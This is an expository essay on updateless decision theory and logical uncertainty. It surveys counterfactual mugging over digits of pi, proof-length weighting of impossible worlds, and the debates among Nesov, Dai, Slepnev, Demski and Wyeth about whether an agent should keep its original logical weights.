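The discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* produced a rule that keeps classical logic: when an impossible supposition implies two incompatible results, accept the one with the shorter proof. Suppose again that the digit is a 3. "If the digit is a 7, accepting returns 11" follows from the rules of the bet in a few lines. "If the digit is a 7, accepting returns −1" is also provable, but only by calculating that the digit is a 3 and then using the contradiction. That proof is much longer, so under this rule the ticket is worth 11 in the world where the digit is a 7.

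A participant asked what happens if the digit has a short proof. The absurd result might then be easier to prove than the sensible one, through no fault of the agent. The reply was that a logical coin may have to be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent, since nobody would agree in advance to a gamble on whether 1 = 1.

Proof lengths also depend on what counts as an axiom. If we add the true digit as an axiom, the absurd result can be proved in only a few lines. Two agents who know different theorems could therefore disagree about what a ticket pays in the same impossible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that it isn't clear that the length of a proof is a good guide to how obvious its conclusion is.

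*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* turns the rule into a set of weights. The workshop had first tried to evaluate a supposition by looking at the most consistent theory that includes it. This failed because arithmetic remains consistent if we add the claim that it is consistent, and also if we add the claim that it is not, so arithmetic would have implied both. The later version compares proofs. If P(L) is the weight of a proof of length L, and the competing results have proofs of lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, the weight of the result whose proof has length L₁ is

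P(L₁) / (P(L₁) + P(L₂) + …).

For example, let P(L) be 2⁻ᴸ, with lengths in bits. If the proof of 11 takes 100 bits and the proof of −1 takes 110, their weights are 1024/1025 and 1/1025, and the ticket is worth about 10.99. If the proof of −1 takes only 101 bits, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the ticket is worth 7.

The *Notes* call proofs "spurious" if they simulate the agent, show that it does not take some action, and then derive absurd results from the assumption that it does. These proofs get small weights if simulating the agent takes a long time. But once a proof has reached a contradiction, it needs only a few more symbols to conclude that the utility is 3^^^3, so this method needs bounded utilities too.

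### Mugged over a digit of pi

Even an impossible world with a clear utility may lose its weight when someone refutes it. This matters in the logical-coin puzzle, where a predictor asks for $1,000 if the millionth digit of pi is even and, if it is odd, gives $1,000,000 to an agent that would have paid. If the odd case has weight q, a policy of paying is worth

1,000,000 × q − 1,000 × (1 − q).

| Weight of the odd case | Value of a policy of paying |
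|---|---|
| 1/2 | $499,500 |
| 1/100 | $9,010 |
| 1/1,001 | $0 |
| 0 | −$1,000 |

An agent that is 99% sure the digit is even should still be willing to pay, and only something very close to a proof should change that. An agent that keeps its original weights after the proof still pays, and loses $1,000 in the only case that was ever possible.

Vladimir Nesov introduced the puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), with smaller sums. In his version, the predictor works out what the agent would do if the digit were different by editing the agent's program. It finds the place where the program checks whether the digit is odd, reverses the result, and runs the rest.

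Dai asked what the predictor would do if the question were whether 0 is odd. He concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a false mathematical statement were true, because the answer depends on how the predictor is written. If the question is instead what the agent would do on being told that the digit of pi is even, the predictor can run the agent with that message as input. Nesov thought that the cases of a digit of pi and the number 0 differed only in degree. A fact about the digit enters the program in one place, while the fact that 1 is odd is involved in so much of the program that it would be much harder to edit.

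A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's essay made a similar objection. Suppose the digit is odd, and the agent always checks. The predictor must decide whether the agent would have paid after verifying that the digit was even. But the agent would have found that it was odd, so the million-dollar case may be undefined. The shorter-proof rule was meant to deal with this. A short proof from the agent's program shows that "if the digit is even, the agent pays", while proving the opposite claim requires calculating the digit. The rule gives the predictor an answer, but one reply conceded that stating the puzzle now looks about as hard as solving it.

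### Paperclips and staples

Dai's version of the puzzle, in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), needs no prediction in its statement. You care only about paperclips, and another agent cares only about staples. A being that has calculated the millionth digit of pi explains how it used the result:

| Millionth digit | Who controls the universe | What the universe can produce |
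|---|---|---|
| Odd | You | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | The staple maximiser | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

The digit is odd, so you are in control. The staple maximiser asks you to hand over the universe, because you would both have agreed to swap before either of you knew the digit. If odd and even are equally likely, swapping gives you an expected 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips and keeping control gives you 5 × 10⁹, so the swap would have been ten billion times as good.

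Dai asked how far this reasoning goes. If you should honour the deal you would have made without knowing the millionth digit, perhaps you should also honour one you would have made without knowing the first digit, or without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. But if you may keep the universe now, it is unclear why you should have agreed to the swap earlier. He compared this to two people building an AI together. They could fix the relative weights of their goals now, or let the AI settle them later, when it knows more about what it can achieve.

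Nesov at first thought you should keep everything. Both agents know the digit, and the staple maximiser has nothing to offer in return, since the universe it would have controlled is impossible. He then noticed that learning the digit seems to make things worse whatever the digit is. Both agents can expect 5 × 10¹⁹ of what they want if they don't know it, but once they do, one gets 10¹⁰ and the other gets nothing. He ended by saying he no longer knew the right decision.

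### The argument for keeping the original weights

Slepnev's argument for paying concerns an AI that writes its own successor.

1. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but its successor will have enough computing power to do so. The successor will face the mugging, and the AI receives whatever the successor wins or loses.

2. The AI has only one thing to decide, which is whether the successor should pay when the predictor asks.

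3. That decision is equivalent to a bet that wins $1,000,000 if the digit is odd and loses $1,000 if it is even. An AI that treats the digit as a fair coin should take the bet, so it should write a successor that pays.

If the AI would refuse to pay after calculating the digit, it now has a reason to replace itself with something that would pay. Slepnev suggests that the AI needs "logical degrees of caring" that no proof can change to avoid this conflict.

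Nesov objected that the AI could leave the decision open by telling the successor to calculate the digit and act on the result. But the predictor asks for money only if the digit is even, so a successor that is asked for money already knows the result without calculating it. The AI therefore still has to choose between yes and no.

Another objection is that proofs differ from ordinary observations. In ordinary updateless choice, an observation tells the agent where it is within a fixed collection of worlds, all of which remain worth caring about. A proof can show that some of the worlds were never in the collection. A commenter on the essay thought this breaks an assumption of updateless theories, and leaned towards not paying. This seems to be the central disagreement. Slepnev's argument shows what an ignorant agent would want its successor to do, but a successor that knows the digit can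 accept this and still ask why the ignorant agent's wishes should matter.

An agent with fixed weights can still use mathematics. In the *Notes*, an agent with a suitable prior pays in the mugging but calculates the digit when someone offers it a straight bet. Suppose the bookmaker's usual bet is on the millionth digit. By the original weights, accepting without calculating is worth 0.2. A program that calculates the digit first, and accepts only if it is a 7, is worth 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, minus the utility lost by calculating. The agent therefore calculates the digit without changing its weights.

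### How much mathematics to set aside

Demski, in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), distinguishes two situations in which ignoring information can be beneficial. In the first, the benefit goes to the agent making the choice. For example, a predictor with limited computing power might reward only agents that don't try to outguess it, so a more powerful agent does better in its actual situation by not calculating the prediction first. In the second, which includes counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to another possible self that the agent no longer believes in. Whether that is a gain depends entirely on the prior, and Demski thinks such cases need more compromise.

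He saw no clear line between ignoring too much mathematics and ignoring too little. He suggested a mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Suppose the number has 1,000 digits, and the agent pays $1,000 if it is not prime and receives $1,000,000 if it is. He asked how many primality tests the agent should run before choosing its policy. The decision can change several times as the number of tests increases.

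| What the agent takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its length | about 1 in 2,300 | about −$570 |
| It is odd | about 1 in 1,150 | about −$130 |
| It is odd and not divisible by 3 | about 1 in 770 | about $300 |
| A full test shows that it is not prime | 0 | −$1,000 |

Slepnev found another difficulty when he wrote the mugging as a short program. His agent searches for short proofs, the predictor can find longer ones, and determining the digit requires a proof that is longer still. The agent pays, but only because it cannot work out what would happen if it refused. It is too weak to calculate the digit, and also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to calculate, so it cannot rule out that the predictor might be able to prove the digit is odd. The predictor could then prove, by explosion, that any agent "would pay if the digit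 were even", and would reward everyone.

Demski replied that a logical inductor might guess from experience that the digit is hard. Slepnev agreed that this could help. The agent could think for a short fixed time, choose a successor using its current prices, and hand over control to it. But a policy chosen with such early prices could be terrible.

How the predictor chooses its question also matters. Someone in the same discussion imagined a predictor that searches for complicated false statements and offers money if they are true. An agent that always pays such a predictor loses $1,000 every time, and no version of it receives the million. Even odds are a sensible starting point only if the predictor would have been just as likely to ask about favourable digits as unfavourable ones.

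### A mistake that lasts for ever

The strongest complaint about fixed logical weights comes from Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). Wyeth regards a bad prior as a set of mistaken beliefs. Learning usually corrects these, but an updateless agent chooses its policy without that correction. Wyeth writes that he would not build a robot with fixed weights over mathematics as well as physics, since it may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

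Suppose an agent initially gives a weight of 1/100 to 13 × 17 being 231, when it is really 221. Every day, a predictor asks the agent for $1,000 because the product is 221, and explains that if the product had been 231, it would have given $1,000,000 to an agent willing to pay. Each offer is worth $9,010 by the original weights, so an agent that still uses them pays $365,000 a year, even though it can now multiply correctly.

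A defender could say that the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world, so the agent has made no mistake and values a world where 13 × 17 is 231. This defence works only if an agent can sensibly care about a false equation, and according to the type-error objection, it can't. The defence also makes the agent's permanent values depend on how good it was at arithmetic when someone fixed its weights.

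Wyeth would instead let the agent choose policies using everything it knows at the time. It would use evidential decision theory, which favours the option that would be the best news about the results. If the agent expects a mugging over a digit it hasn't calculated, it can commit to paying. If it already knows the digit is even when it first considers the mugging, it refuses. An impossible world then affects the agent only through commitments it made while that world still seemed possible.

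A weakness of this approach is that an agent able to rewrite itself might make far-reaching commitments in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing, and so end up with the same problem. Wyeth hopes the agent would need to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to rewrite itself, and would know more by then. He also accepts that a long series of rewrites might leave a policy that no simple theory describes.

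### Open-minded updatelessness

In 2024 Demski defended a compromise called open-minded updatelessness. One of its originators describes it as letting an agent revise its prior when the agent becomes aware of new possibilities or rethinks what a good prior should be.

Demski began with a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week forever. A predictor asks for $100 each week because of a single coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 each week if the coin had landed the other way. An ordinary updateless agent always pays, since each week's offer is as good as the last. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if a digit of pi replaces the coin toss.

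He also described a prior that gives a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who richly reward any agent whose policy is to update. An updateless agent with this prior may refuse muggings on Earth to earn that reward. It would keep acting this way however long it lived on Earth, whereas an agent that updates would disregard the lizards once it had seen enough of Earth. Any prior broad enough to learn from is likely to contain some nonsense of this kind.

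The alternative is a condition Demski calls eventual learning. Let Pₙ be the original prior after n days of updating. On day t, the agent chooses the policy that is best by P_f(t), where f(t) may lag behind t but must grow without limit. If f(t) is half of t, an agent that proves on day 10 that a digit is even keeps paying until day 20, when it starts using P₁₀ and the impossible world loses its weight. Demski uses this condition to show that updateless agents can fail to learn, but he doesn't insist that every rational agent must satisfy it.

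He sketches bargaining as another way to limit the payments. Suppose the predictor will ask five times, and the agent starts with $500. The agent maximises the product of what its two possible selves end up with, instead of the average.

| Times the agent pays | Money if the predictor asks | Money if the coin lands the other way | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
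| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

Under the product rule, the best policy is to pay twice, whereas maximising the average would mean paying all five times and leaving one self with nothing. But the product rule departs from the expected-utility sum, because the value of a further payment depends on how much each self already has.

Demski's best reason for changing the weights is that we don't know exactly what our own prior is. If we had narrowed it down to two candidates, and one would lead to disaster by the other's standards, we would want a powerful AI to find out which was right and stop giving weight to the wrong one.

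A commenter thought that an ordinary updateless agent could already do this, and Demski's reply uses an AI that is equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. Following the evidence achieves 90 if puppies are right and 100 if rainbows are right, for an average of 95. Always making rainbows averages only 50, so an updateless agent learns what it values. But suppose each set of values gives equal weight to what happens in the other world. Always making rainbows then scores 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while following the evidence still scores 95, so the agent makes rainbows even after finding proof that puppies were right.

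Critics replied that there is no general way to tell safe updates from harmful ones, since a predictor could punish any of them. Updating makes an agent give up some bargains, but without it the agent is stuck with its prior. Demski answered that in repeated cases an agent can accept some of the bargains and refuse the rest. Other commenters preferred a simpler division, where agents keep their original weights for physical possibilities but update on mathematics. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It loses the million dollars in the logical mugging unless it committed itself beforehand, but one commenter doubted that such muggings would be common.

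### Dai's doubts

Dai wrote in 2023 that he was no longer sure updateless decision theory was on the right track. The theory had seemed to solve several problems at once, but others stayed open much longer than he expected. He now thought its main lesson might be that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised.

One of Dai's examples is a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal agents, who consider only what their own actions cause. They meet in random pairs, unable to tell which kind they are facing, and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If nine-tenths of the population are updateless and cooperate, they average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while the causal agents defect and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. A commenter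 suggested that any small group would have this advantage. Dai pointed out that a few updateless agents in a mostly causal population would do no better than the rest, so causal agents have no clear reason to become updateless.

Another of Dai's doubts bears on the mugging. An updateless agent's utility function is defined over whole worlds and gives no special weight to the self making the choice. But people seem to care more about their present selves than about other versions of themselves. Someone who has just seen a proof that the digit is even may want to keep the $1,000 because it is their own, and may not value the other self's million at all. Dai noted that such self-centred values are unstable, because an agent that has them would want to change them, but he didn't think updateless theories had solved the problem by assuming that agents lack them.
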